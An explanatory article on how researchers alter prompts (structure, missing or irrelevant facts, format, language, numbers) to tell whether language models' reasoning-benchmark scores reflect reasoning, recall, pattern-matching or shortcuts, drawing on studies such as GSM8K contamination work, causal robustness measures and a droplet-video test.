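# How changes in prompt structure, information, format and language affect language models' reasoning scores, and what this shows about a benchmark

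## What a reasoning score claims and how a changed prompt tests it

A benchmark is a set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI system does something. Each question with its answer is an item, and the share of items the system gets right is its score, or accuracy. Many benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have the word "reasoning" in their name or description. But these models are trained on enormous amounts of text, which may include the benchmark itself, so a high score may come from something other than reasoning, such as recalling the answers. One way to check is to change the questions and see how the model's answers change.

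Here is an item of the sort found in GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems:

> A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9. How many are left?

Four trays of 6 make 24, and 24 less 9 is 15. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and that a particular set of problems matters only as a sign of that. The ability behind the items, here multi-step arithmetic reasoning, is called the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as those of personality.

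### How often benchmark authors make the case

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well researchers support the step from score to construct. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers answered 21 questions about the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and its authors' claims. Reasoning benchmarks made up 18.5% of the 445.

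Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity, but that figure includes weak evidence. A paper could qualify by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. These percentages are imprecise, since agreement between reviewers averaged only 0.524 on the 46 papers that two of them coded separately, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Even with these two weaknesses, it is unlikely that most papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

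Bean and colleagues also used GSM8K as an example, and judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. But they thought contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data) had probably raised scores over the years. They were less comfortable extending the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

A benchmark's label is not a reliable guide to what the benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, which is not what we would expect if the two kinds measured separate things. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than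 a shared subject did. This does not prove that reasoning benchmarks really measure knowledge, because a general ability that raises a model's scores on everything would produce the same correlations, and Desai and colleagues had not removed its effect. Rankings only compare models with each other, so researchers have to change the questions to learn how a single model reaches its answers.

### Three ways to reach 15

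A model that answers 15 may have used the facts in the prompt to work out, step by step, what happens to the rolls. The benchmark is meant to measure this reasoning.

A model may instead have met the problem before and be answering by recall, which means using what it learned in training and not the material in the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for recall by giving models only the opening of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. Given only 80% of each question, it got 63.8% of the final answers right.

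The second of those numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried the completion test on problems from two recent contests, one of them held after every model in the study had been released. With 60% of the text showing, no model completed an unseen problem exactly. With 80% showing, models did so in 8.6% of cases, because the missing text was often a stock request such as "Find m+n". On MATH-500, showing 80% of the text hides eight words or fewer in 73% of problems, so a model may well guess the rest of the question and then solve it. This problem does not affect the 54.6%. Failure to recite a benchmark, however, is weaker evidence that a model never saw it. Anand found almost no model-specific recall in models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen2.5-Math, even though the parent model recites readily. Such a model may still benefit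 from having seen the questions after it has lost the ability to recite them.

A model can also be familiar with a type of question without having seen the exact item. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to work out the next question, while the second can answer it by completing a pattern. Relying on a pattern can cause errors when a question only looks familiar. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. Most of the models treated more than a third of the lookalikes as riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro usually treated them as literal questions.

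The remaining possibility is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the item is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. In the baker problem, one such rule is "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third", which gives 15 every time without any understanding of trays or sales.

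Several years before the release of ChatGPT, language researchers showed that models could use shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model that never saw the premise. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets, and on the best-known one, SNLI, it scored 69% against 34%. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% on SNLI with a simple word-counting classifier and traced the clues to the crowd workers who had written the hypotheses. For example, workers asked for a false sentence often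 added "not" or "nobody". Researchers still train such models to expose clues of this kind, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted ideas from software testing to build CheckList, a suite that tests a model by editing its input. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the output. For example, swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline should not alter the sentiment a model assigns to it. In a directional test, the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for instance, should not make the model rate it as more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed the first of these tests on 20.8% of cases and the second on 34.6%.

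### The baker in other forms

The same logic applies to reasoning items. An intervention is a deliberate change to one feature of a prompt while the others stay fixed, and a variant is the resulting item.

| Form | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9. How many are left? | 15 |
| Structural change | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and bakes 9 more. How many are there? | 33 |
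| Missing fact | A baker fills some trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9. How many are left? | No answer follows |
| Irrelevant fact | A baker fills 4 trays, three of them blue, with 6 rolls each and sells 9. How many are left? | 15 |
| Format change | The original, followed by "Answer in JSON" (a notation that programs can read) | {"answer": 15} |
| Translation | Ein Bäcker füllt 4 Bleche mit je 6 Brötchen und verkauft 9. Wie viele bleiben übrig? | 15 |

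The blue trays, the JSON and the German are answer-preserving changes because they keep the correct answer and the reasoning behind it the same. Baking 9 more and hiding the number of trays are answer-changing changes because they make a different answer correct or leave no correct answer. It is hard to hold everything else fixed. In the structural variant, the closing question also had to change, because asking how many rolls are "left" would be odd when none have been removed.

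The structural variant exposes the shortcut. A model that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third will answer 15 again, as will one that recalls the old item. Only a model that distinguishes selling from baking has a sound basis for answering 33.

### Score sensitivity and answer sensitivity

People often call a model "sensitive" to a change without saying whether its score or its answers changed. Score sensitivity is the model's accuracy on the variants minus its accuracy on the originals. Answer sensitivity is the share of items where the model's answer to the variant differs from its answer to the original.

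Imagine 100 items like the baker's, and two models that get all of them right. One reasons and the other recites. Now make the structural change throughout. The reasoner gives 100 new answers, all correct, so its answer sensitivity is 100% and its score sensitivity is zero. The reciter gives the same 100 answers as before, all of them now wrong, so its answer sensitivity is zero and its score falls by 100 points. Here a reasoner's answers have to change while its accuracy need not, and answers that stay put are the bad sign. (If the change also makes the problems harder, even a reasoner will lose some points to ordinary slips.)

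When the prompt omits a necessary fact, the score depends on what the grader counts as right. Without the number of trays, a reasoner cannot work out 15, so its accuracy on the old answer should fall, nearly to zero if lucky guesses are rare. If the grader marks the same replies against "no answer follows", a reasoner that points out the gap scores 100%. A model that still says 15 did not get it from the prompt. One such reply could be a guess, but a few dozen across a benchmark would be hard to explain without recall or some other leak.

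An answer-preserving change to a prompt leaves the correct answer the same, so an item can switch between right and wrong only if the model's answer changes. Accuracy therefore cannot change by more than the share of items whose answers changed, but it can change by much less. If ten items go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

In practice, a model's accuracy can stay steady across rewordings while its answers to individual questions change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and gave them to 13 models. They turned off random sampling of words so that chance could not produce the differences. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points. On a sample of about 150 MATH-500 problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both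 on the original wordings and by majority vote across all wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 9.7% of the problems. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, they differed on 23% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, again with the same accuracy both ways. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, report that on average 15–30% of questions drew two or more different answers from a model across paraphrases. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found that some logic problems changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right while the score stayed steady. None of Faghih and colleagues' 13 models is newer than spring 2025, and the larger Qwen 3 models were steadier than the small ones, so current systems probably change their answers less often, but their accuracy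 alone will not show how much less.

Researchers learn more when they make several interventions on the same questions and compare the results, which together form the model's sensitivity pattern. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two edits to school arithmetic problems in 11 languages. DeepSeek's distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's output) had solved these problems without written working, so they might have recalled the answers. The first edit changed one number so that the old answer should no longer be right. Without working, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. For the largest model in English, the rate was 32% without working and 20% when it could write out its steps. These rates overstate recall because around 10% of the edited questions accidentally kept their old answer. The second edit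 reworded the question without changing the answer, and the same model scored 81% without working and 99% with it.

A model that only recited answers would have kept the old one nearly every time, so most of these answers came from some fresh calculation. It is less certain that this calculation was reasoning. When the baker has 5 trays, the rule "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third" gives the correct answer, 21. Changing a number can therefore expose recall but not a shortcut like this one, which shows up only when the problem changes from selling to baking.

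## Predicting which changes should move the score

Changing the baker's sale into more baking exposes the shortcut only because someone thought of the shortcut first. Before running any model, researchers need to list the ways it could be getting the right answers and, for each one, write down how each change should affect the score if the model works that way. If they wait until they have the results, they can too easily find an explanation that fits.

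Psychologists have worked this way with children for decades. In the balance-scale task, a child sees a beam with blocks on both sides and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. Robert Siegler proposed four rules children might follow, from counting only the blocks (Rule I) up to multiplying the number of blocks by their distance from the center, which is correct (Rule IV). *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists the score that each rule predicts on each type of item, and a better rule does not always predict a better score. Suppose one side has more blocks, the other side's blocks sit further out, and the side with more blocks goes down. A child using Rule I gets every such item right, while a child using Rule III, who knows that distance matters but not how to combine it with number, guesses among the three answers and scores 33%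 on average.

Later researchers added another rule because some children add blocks and distance when they should multiply. With one block at distance 6 on the left and three blocks at distance 3 on the right, a child who adds gets 7 against 6 and expects the left side to go down. Multiplying gives 6 against 9, so the right side should go down. Both rules give the same answer on many other items, and a researcher who had not thought of the adding rule could easily have left out the items that distinguish them. Hofman and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of the original method. Another is that it matches each child to the closest rule without allowing for measurement error.

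In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a case in which researchers missed a rival explanation. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies who had watched a puppet show reached for a puppet that helped another one up a hill rather than one that pushed it down. They had already checked that the babies did not simply like upward movement. In 2012, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top, but only in the helping scene. When this group moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed, and when both scenes had a bounce, they split evenly. The 2007 study's lead author disputed this explanation. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant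 preference.

### Five ways to answer the baker problem

Solvers for the baker problem could include a system that reasons from the prompt, one that recalls the published answer, one that matches the problem to a familiar type, one that reads only the answer options and one that always gives the same answer. To include the last two, we can give the problem the options 6, 15, 21 and 33. Suppose there are 100 items like this one. Each item keeps its options in the same order in every version, and the correct answer appears in each position 25 times.

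The numbers in the table are illustrative, not measured. Each cell gives the expected accuracy in percent and, for the variants, whether the solver's answer changes.

| Solver | Original (15) | Reworded (15) | Three trays blue (15) | 5 trays (21) | Bakes 9 more (33) | Number of trays hidden (scored as 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the prompt | 100 | 100, same | 100, same | 100, moves | 100, moves | 33, mostly moves |
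| Recalls the published answer | 100 | 100, same | 100, same | 0, same | 0, same | 100, same |
| Matches a familiar type | 100 | 100, same | 0, moves | 100, moves | 0, same | 25, mostly moves |
| Reads only the options | 40 | 40, same | 40, same | 20, same | 20, same | 40, same |
| Always picks option C | 25 | 25, same | 25, same | 25, same | 25, same | 25, same |

The type-matcher follows the multiply-and-subtract shortcut, so when three of the four trays are blue, it computes 4 × 3 − 6 and answers 6. The options-reader uses some clue that leads it to the published answer 40% of the time, and it spreads its other choices evenly, so it is right only 20% of the time when 21 or 33 becomes correct. When the number of trays is hidden, even the reasoner has to guess, but it can rule out 6 because that would take two and a half trays, so it guesses among the other three options.

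Filling in the table also requires defining each solver precisely. The reciter here recognizes an item after small edits. A reciter that needed the exact wording would drop to 25% when the item was reworded, so it would need its own row. The rows also depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to test whether a model infers a grammar from examples in the prompt, the main alternative to include is a model that already knows the language.

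Rewording changes none of the five solvers' answers or scores, so a model that stays steady under rewording has given no evidence of reasoning. The 5-tray version exposes the reciter but not the type-matcher. Changing 4 trays to 400 doesn't expose the type-matcher either, because it and the reasoner both answer 2,391. More baking does expose it, but the type-matcher and the reciter both still answer 15, so the 5-tray version is needed to tell them apart. The options-reader and the solver that always picks C differ only in their scores, which in a real experiment might be too close to distinguish them. Shuffling the options separates them, because the options-reader follows its preferred number to a new position while the other solver still picks C.

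The table also predicts particular wrong answers. If a model answers 6 when some trays are blue, and makes the equivalent error on dozens of similar items, that is better evidence for the type-matching rule than a low score would be. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues argue in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* that many different processes can produce the same success, so researchers studying animals or machines should look for signatures, the errors and biases typical of one process.

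*The Riddle Riddle* predicted that models guided by the look of a question would do worse on the literal lookalikes than on real riddles, and would give the lookalikes clever, riddle-style answers. Both predictions held, and 90.8% of the models' errors on the lookalikes came from looking for a trick. People scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the lookalikes, so the lookalikes were not simply harder. Models also did better on riddles they had memorized and worse on the lookalikes of those riddles, as we would expect if they were recalling answers. The researchers had filed their scoring plan in advance, but later found that some riddles had a valid literal answer and some lookalikes a valid clever one. They accepted these answers and reported the results under both scorings, which led to the same conclusions. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the study does not show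 how they would do with it.

Real models will rarely match one row. A model that reasons on 80 of the 100 items and recalls the other 20 will score 80% when the baker bakes 9 more, and so will a model that reasons on 80 and matches types on 20. Their scores again differ on the 5-tray version, where the first model will score 80% and the second 100%.

### Comparing the answers that should change with those that should not

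Researchers can also compare, without a list of solvers, how often a model's answer changes when it should and how often it changes when it should not. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, based this comparison on causal inference, the study of how to measure cause and effect. They divided a word problem into its numbers, its operations and its remaining wording. When a model reasons soundly, the numbers affect its answer only by determining the correct result. If the numbers also affect the answer directly, perhaps because the model favors numbers that were common in its training data, the answer can change even when the correct result stays the same.

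Stolfo and colleagues changed the numbers in word problems and measured how often a model's answer changed. The direct effect is the share of pairs on which the answer changes even though the correct result stays the same. For example, a school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms has 130 classrooms, and so does a school with 65 buildings of 2. The total effect is the share on which the answer changes when the correct result also changes. If Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends, each gets 3, but with 35 candies and 5 friends, each gets 7. A perfect reasoner has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 1. Researchers need both figures because a model that always gives the same answer has 0 for both, and one that guesses at random among hundreds of numbers has nearly 1 for both.

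Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT-type models, which had to give the answer as the very next word, with no written working. Most of the smaller ones changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003, had a direct effect of only 0.17 on problems with two numbers, meaning that it changed its answer on 17% of the pairs where it should have kept it. On problems with three numbers, the direct effect was 0.87. As a check, they also deleted the question from the problems, and the effects of the two kinds of change became about equal, as they would for a model that was guessing.

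These models are now far out of date, but researchers still use the comparison. Thatikonda and colleagues, for example, change one logical element of a problem at a time and record whether the correct label changes with it. If researchers change only the numbers, the comparison can fail to distinguish a type-matcher from a reasoner. The baker's type-matcher would keep its answer for 8 trays of 3 and change it for 5 trays of 6, so its total effect would be 1 and its direct effect 0, the same as the reasoner's. Stolfo and colleagues guarded against this by changing the text as well. In one of their pairs, the solver must subtract 6 from 23 in a problem about whistles and add the same two numbers in a problem about shells. Dividing the total effect by the direct effect gives a selectivity ratio, but this ratio can mislead. When Stolfo and colleagues measured the effects by the model's confidence,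 GPT-NeoX-20B had a ratio of about 1,000, yet the shares of changed answers differed by only 5.2 points.

### Why a bigger change may add nothing

Changing 4 trays to 400 was no better than changing 4 to 5. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems whose inputs and output are positive numbers. The theorem also gives how many different changes researchers need.

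To see how it works, leave out the sale and ask only how many rolls the baker has made. There are two inputs, the number of trays *t* and the number of rolls per tray *p*, and the correct answer is *t* × *p*. Suppose that a system's answer always has the form

answer = *k* × *t*^*a* × *p*^*b*

where *k* is a constant. Khanbayov and colleagues call such a system a log-linear policy. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how much the answer depends on each input, and an exponent of zero means that the system ignores that input. A reasoner has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. A tray-counter that assumes 6 rolls on every tray has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A system that always answers 24 has zero for both. All three are right about 4 trays of 6.

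Now multiply the trays by *x* and the rolls per tray by *y*. The new answer divided by the old one is the response ratio *r*, in which *k* cancels out, and taking logarithms gives

log *r* = *a* log *x* + *b* log *y*

Each change therefore gives one linear equation for the two unknown exponents. The pair (log *x*, log *y*) is a row in what Khanbayov and colleagues call the design matrix. With base-2 logarithms, doubling an input gives 1, halving it gives −1 and leaving it unchanged gives 0.

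| Change from 4 trays of 6 | Row | Reasoner | Tray-counter | Always 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trays of 12 | (0, 1) | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 trays of 48 | (0, 3) | 192 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 trays of 3 | (1, −1) | 24 | 48 | 24 |

With 12 rolls per tray, the tray-counter and the constant system give the same answer, and the reasoner gives a different one. With 48 rolls per tray, the reasoner's answer is further from theirs, but the other two still agree. The row (0, 3) is three times (0, 1), so the larger change repeats an equation the researchers already have, which fixes *b* but not *a*. With 8 trays of 3 rolls, the reasoner and the constant system agree, and the tray-counter gives a different answer.

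Together, the 12-roll and 8-tray changes separate all three. For the reasoner, the ratio of 2 in the 12-roll version gives *b* = 1, and the ratio of 1 in the 8-tray version gives *a* − *b* = 0, so *a* = 1. This works because neither row is a multiple of the other. The number of independent rows is the rank of the matrix, and by the theorem, the responses determine every exponent if and only if the rank equals the number of inputs. There must therefore be at least as many changes as inputs. Enlarging the same change may make its effect easier to distinguish from random variation, but it cannot raise the rank.

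The paper's title slightly overstates its theorem. The 12-roll version fixes *b* by itself, so it is enough to test whether a system uses the number of rolls per tray. Researchers need more changes to show that the system uses all of its inputs, or to find out how a system that ignores one input uses the others.

The proof covers only numerical outputs that scale with their inputs by fixed powers. This excludes even the full baker problem, in which the baker sells 9 rolls. Doubling the trays from 4 to 8 raises the correct answer from 15 to 39, a ratio of 2.6, but doubling them again raises it to 87, a ratio of about 2.2, so even a perfect reasoner has no fixed exponent. Right-or-wrong scores have no exponents either. For most reasoning benchmarks, the theorem is therefore only a guide, but it is still useful when two explanations predict the same response to a change, because it favors trying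 a different kind of change over a stronger one.

### What a system can score without looking

A system that ignores the input under test will still get some items right, and the score it can reach is the blind baseline. In the table of five solvers, a system that ignores everything gets 25%, but one that ignores only the story and reads the options gets 40%, so researchers have to say which input the system ignores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes tasks where the baseline was very easy to reach, because the grader passed an agent that returned nothing, although the agent could neither look up information nor interpret ticket rules.

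Researchers usually estimate the baseline by removing an input and running the model again, as language researchers did in 2018 when they hid the premises of inference problems. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, tests models without the image and, separately, without the question. Multiple-choice items keep their answer options when the question is removed, so a model can still score by finding clues in them.

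A model can pass such a test and still rely very little on the images. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Accuracy fell nearly to chance without the picture, so the models were using it. But when the researchers deleted 75% of the image tokens, the pieces of encoded image passed to the language model, the scores of two of the models fell by only about 3%. Lan and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the tokens may repeat each other's information, a rough impression of the scene may be enough, or the model may be filling in missing information based on what usually appears together in text.

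Deleting more tokens would not settle which reason is right. Lan and colleagues also replaced the object in the picture with an unrelated one, which changed the correct answer from yes to no. Six models still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases. Repeated information in the tokens cannot easily explain this, because the object was no longer in the picture. The models were probably relying on the rest of the scene, the wording of the question, or both.

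Removing an input shows what one model does without it. Khanbayov and colleagues instead calculated the best score any blind system could get on their task. A model watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed and the distance between the ruler's marks. In one third of the items, the ruler has its true scale of 1.5875 mm (a sixteenth of an inch) per mark. The researchers relabeled it to half that scale in another third and to double in the remaining third. A reported scale counts as correct if it is within 10% of the labeled one.

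The acceptable answers therefore run from about 0.71 to 0.87 mm for the halved scale, 1.43 to 1.75 mm for the true scale and 2.86 to 3.49 mm for the doubled scale. These ranges do not overlap, so no single number can be correct in more than one condition. A system that ignores the scale can therefore score at most 1/3, which it reaches by always answering 1.5875. Choosing numbers at random cannot raise its expected score above 1/3, because that score is an average of scores that are each 1/3 or less. If the conditions have different numbers of items, the limit is the largest condition's share of the items.

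The argument assumes that the ranges do not overlap. If the scales were 1, 1.1 and 2 mm, the answer 1.05 would be correct in two conditions and the limit would rise to 2/3. The argument also assumes that nothing in the video or prompt except the scale reveals the condition. Otherwise, a system could beat the limit without looking at the scale.

A score above the limit by more than chance would allow shows that a model is using the scale, but a score below it doesn't rule this out, since the model may use the scale badly. With only 243 answers, a model would need a true rate of about 41% to give an 80% chance of detecting that it beats 1/3, and a higher rate if its answers to the same clip tend to agree.

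### Three models and a falling droplet

Khanbayov and colleagues ran the test on 27 clips with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B. A system that really measures speed has to use the droplet's movement in pixels, the number of millimeters per pixel and the number of frames per second. The researchers therefore planned three changes. Relabeling the ruler should change the reported speed by the same factor. Enlarging or shrinking the whole picture, including the ruler, should not change the reported speed. Stating a different frame rate in the prompt should change the reported speed in proportion.

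On the scale question, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL each got 0 of 243 right, and Gemini got 1 of 240. All three scored far below the blind limit because they kept giving round numbers that were wrong in every condition. Qwen3-VL answered 1 mm every time and Gemini nearly every time, while Qwen2.5-VL usually answered 0.5 mm. A model that always answered 1.6 mm would have scored a third without using the video. The researchers confirmed this by instructing each model to ignore the video and report fixed values, including the true scale of 1.5875 mm. All three complied on all 81 items and scored exactly 1/3, higher than any of them scored without that instruction. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models looked at the ruler, and it is more informative that their answers hardly changed when the scale did.

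The reported speeds are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL's speed should have halved when the scale was halved and doubled when it was doubled, but it averaged about 0.8 times the original in both cases. These results imply exponents of +0.33 and −0.31, respectively. No single exponent fits both, so the model is not log-linear, and the theorem cannot be used to identify which inputs it uses, even though Qwen2.5-VL was the only model tested with all three changes. Gemini's speeds varied too much from item to item to classify. Qwen3-VL's average speed rose by 59% when the picture doubled in size, whereas a constant answer would not have changed. That fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that none of the models can be distinguished from the same model told to ignore the video.

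All 27 clips come from one recording session, and the ruler was easy to misread. Khanbayov and colleagues first took its marks for millimeters and corrected this only after collecting their data. To test whether the models failed only because they misread the ruler, the researchers also gave them the scale in words. A model that could convert pixels to millimeters should then have changed its speed estimates with the scale and kept them steady when the picture changed size. None of the three did, so they may have trouble with the conversion itself or with a prompt that combines video and written measurements.

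## Changing the structure of the problem

The structure of a problem is what a solver must work out to answer it. Turning the baker's sale into more baking changed an operation. Researchers can also add a step, ask for a different quantity or change a rule of the task, as in the table below. Its last column gives the answer that the multiply-and-subtract shortcut produces.

| Change | Variant of the baker problem | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
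|---|---|---|---|
| Extra step | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 9 and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags? | 3 | 15 |
| Unknown quantity | A baker fills some trays with 6 rolls each, sells 9 and has 15 left. How many trays? | 4 | 39 |
| Rule | All numbers here are in base 8. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 11. How many are left? | 17 | 13 |

(In base 8, "11" means one eight and one, which is nine, and "17" means one eight and seven, which is 15.)

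A model that reasons should get all three right, apart from slips, which become more likely with more steps. Researchers also need a reliable answer key. A program can compute the answers to arithmetic problems written from a template, and a solver can find the answers to logic puzzles. When the edits are too varied for either, experts have to work through each variant by hand. If the edited problem asks for a different quantity, researchers can check the answer by putting it back into the problem, where 4 trays must leave 15 rolls. But the 4 also appeared in the original problem, so a model that has memorized the original can give that answer without calculating, unless the researchers change the numbers as well.

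### Editing one logical operator

Thatikonda and colleagues edited problems from three benchmarks. FOLIO problems require deciding whether a conclusion follows from some statements, Logical Deduction contains puzzles about the order of objects, and AR-LSAT contains questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers translated each problem into symbols, and a program changed one operator, such as "or" to "and" or "left of" to "right of". A solver found the new answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the English sentence to match the change. Human annotators accepted 89 of 90 sampled rewrites. The main tests used seven small and mid-sized open models.

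In one experiment, the researchers made successive edits to problems without changing their final answers. The reasoning could still change, so these edits do not fully meet the earlier definition of answer-preserving changes. This experiment produced the steady scores mentioned earlier. With step-by-step prompting, Gemma 3 27B's score on FOLIO rose from 81.2% to 82.1% after one edit, a gain of one problem in 117, while 11 of the 68 edited problems switched between right and wrong.

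The scoring method also understated the drop in accuracy. When a problem allowed no further edit, Thatikonda and colleagues counted the model's answer to the original. Qwen3 4B's score on AR-LSAT fell from 84.8% to 83.5% after three edits, but only 26 of the 230 problems had a third edit. The reported figures imply that the model got three of those 26 wrong after answering them correctly in their original form, and made no gains, so its accuracy on them fell by 11.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that reasons before answering, switched on 23% of the AR-LSAT problems with three edits and on almost none of the Logical Deduction puzzles.

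In the other experiment, each variant had a single edit that either kept the correct answer or changed it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same problems before editing.

| Model | FOLIO, answer kept | FOLIO, answer changed | Deduction, answer kept | Deduction, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −5.6 | −27.3 | −4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.4 | −29.3 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
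| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | +3.4 | −7.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | +2.8 | −13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | −4.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | +3.1 | −8.2 |

Scores may have dropped when the answer changed because the models were falling back on familiar problems and their answers. To test this, Thatikonda and colleagues counted how often a model still gave the old answer, and treated anything significantly above 10% as a warning sign. On FOLIO, Gemma 3 27B gave the old answer on 19 of the 69 edited problems (27.5%). But FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), and the model got about 43% of the edited problems wrong. If its errors had split evenly between the two wrong answers, it would have given the old one on about 15 problems (22%). The difference could easily be chance.

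The Logical Deduction results are better evidence. Gemma 3 27B lost 13 points on the edited puzzles, but Qwen3 4B lost almost nothing, so the edits probably did not make the puzzles much harder. About half of Gemma's errors were the old answer, even though puzzles with up to seven objects have many other possible wrong answers. Still, only one clue in each puzzle was changed, so a model that mishandled that clue could reach the old answer without having seen the original. On FOLIO, six of the seven models, including Qwen3 4B, lost 16 points or more, as we would expect if the edited problems were harder. Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a new answer often takes substantially different reasoning, and that this may explain the drop.

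### Adding steps and changing how they connect

Longer problems give even a good reasoner more chances to make a mistake. *CogniLoad* (2025) generates logic puzzles of adjustable length, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, fell from 97% with 20 statements to 27% with 250. If the model had the same independent chance of error on each statement, 97% accuracy with 20 statements would imply a success rate of about 99.85% per statement and about 68% accuracy with 250. A constant error rate therefore explains less than half of the fall. The rest might come from having to keep track of more information at once, which is a limit on reasoning but not a sign of recall.

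To study how steps depend on each other, researchers need to hold the length fixed. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this with 2-SAT puzzles. In 2-SAT, every rule says that at least one of two things is true, and the solver has to decide whether all the rules can hold together. "Ann stays home or Ben comes" is such a rule, and it means the same as "if Ann comes, Ben comes". Here is a party with four rules:

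> If Ann comes, Ben comes. If Ben comes, Ann stays home. If Ann stays home, Cara comes. If Cara comes, Ann comes.

No guest list satisfies all the rules. If Ann comes, the rules about Ben imply that she stays home, and if she stays home, the rules about Cara imply that she comes. A 2-SAT puzzle has no solution exactly when it contains a loop like this one. Changing the last rule to "if Cara comes, Ann stays home" breaks the loop, and Cara can then come alone.

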